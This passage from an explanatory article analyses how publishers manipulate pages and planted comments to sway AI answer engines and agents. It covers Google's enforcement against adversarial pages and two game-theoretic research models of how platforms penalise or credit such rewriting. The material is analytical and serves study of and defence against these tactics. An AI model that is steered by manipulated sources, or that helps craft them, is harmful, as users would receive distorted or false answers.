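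This kind of enforcement can help honest owners even when it misses many violations. Suppose Google removes half of all adversarial pages before any agent sees them. In the example with *k* = 2 and *g* = 20, a fraudster then needs agents to accept 20% of claims, instead of 10%, to break even, so honest pages get twice as much business. Agents still gain nothing from the claim, because the adversarial share of the pages they see returns to 10%. Agents benefit only if Google removes more than 90% of adversarial pages, or more than 99% if *k* is 0.2.

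A comment planted to influence AI answers would break the general rule, but it is a harder case because Google would have to tell it apart from sincere comments. Lowering the rank of the whole discussion would punish everyone else who contributed to it. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't protect an agent that finds pages another way.

### Two models of publishers and AI platforms

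Publishers who use GEO also adapt to a platform's rules, and the platform adapts in response. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a publisher sees the platform's current defence and decides how to rewrite its pages. It can improve their content or add features that attract citations without helping the reader. The platform compares the pages before and after the rewrite, guesses which method the publisher used and decides how strongly to penalise it.

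Manipulative pages are hard to penalise without harming good ones, because good pages often have the same features, such as clear headings and precise figures. Let *ρ* be the correlation between quality and manipulation. In a simple version of the model's formula, suppose the best penalty is proportional to 0.3 − 0.5*ρ*, where 0.3 is the benefit of suppressing manipulation and 0.5*ρ* is the harm to good content. The penalty shrinks as *ρ* rises and reaches zero at *ρ* = 0.6. The platform and publisher can then settle into what the paper calls an inert outcome, where the platform barely penalises manipulation and the publisher gains little by improving its content.

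The proposed remedy penalises manipulation, but it also gives a rewritten page credit for making factual details from the earlier version easier to find, such as a pair of earbuds' eight-hour battery life. Unsupported additions such as "industry-leading" get no credit and count as suspicious. The platform then places pages with a better balance of credit and suspicion earlier among the sources it gives the model.

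In simulations with three sets of questions and three language models, this rule had the best combined score for platform and publisher in all nine cases, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The researchers call the result a win for both sides, but publishers' visibility was slightly lower than without any rewriting in eight of the nine cases. They treat changes of up to five points as no change.

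The rule rewards consistency rather than truth, because it checks a claim against the earlier version of the same page, written by the same owner. An adversary who lied about the battery from the start would earn credit for making the lie more prominent. The researchers chose this test partly because an attacker can create outside support, as the simulated support page showed. Their rule can discourage publishers from inventing new claims, but an agent would still need other evidence to believe the original claim.

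*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies how a platform should divide credit among the publishers it cites. Each publisher chooses how far to move its document from what the publisher originally wanted to say. It gains from being cited but loses from moving. The platform's answer is a weighted average of the documents it uses and its own knowledge. Publishers keep making changes that benefit them until none can gain from another.

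If the closest document to the answer gets all the credit, this process rarely ends, because a tiny edit can take everything from a rival. The researchers prove that it always ends under a *linear rule*, provided the answer draws on every publisher's document. With five publishers, a publisher's share under the version they simulate is

1/5 + (average distance of the others − own distance)/5.

If a publisher's distance from the answer is 0.1 and the others average 0.3, that publisher gets 24% of the credit instead of all of it. A small edit brings only a small gain, so publishers have less reason to keep editing in response to one another. The guarantee fails if the platform uses only the few most relevant documents, as systems that search the open web usually do.

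A stable market isn't always better for users. In the simulations, giving all the credit to the closest document usually led to more relevant answers and citations, although publishers had to distort their documents more. Dekel and colleagues therefore conclude that the best rule depends on how much a platform values publishers' interests, relevant answers and relevant citations.

Their model measures relevance but not truth, so a false document can receive as much credit as a true one. It also treats every document as the work of a separate publisher. If one owner wrote three of five documents and the platform averaged them equally, that owner would determine 60% of the average. Neither model lets new publishers enter, so neither shows whether its rule would still work when adding another page costs about a dollar.
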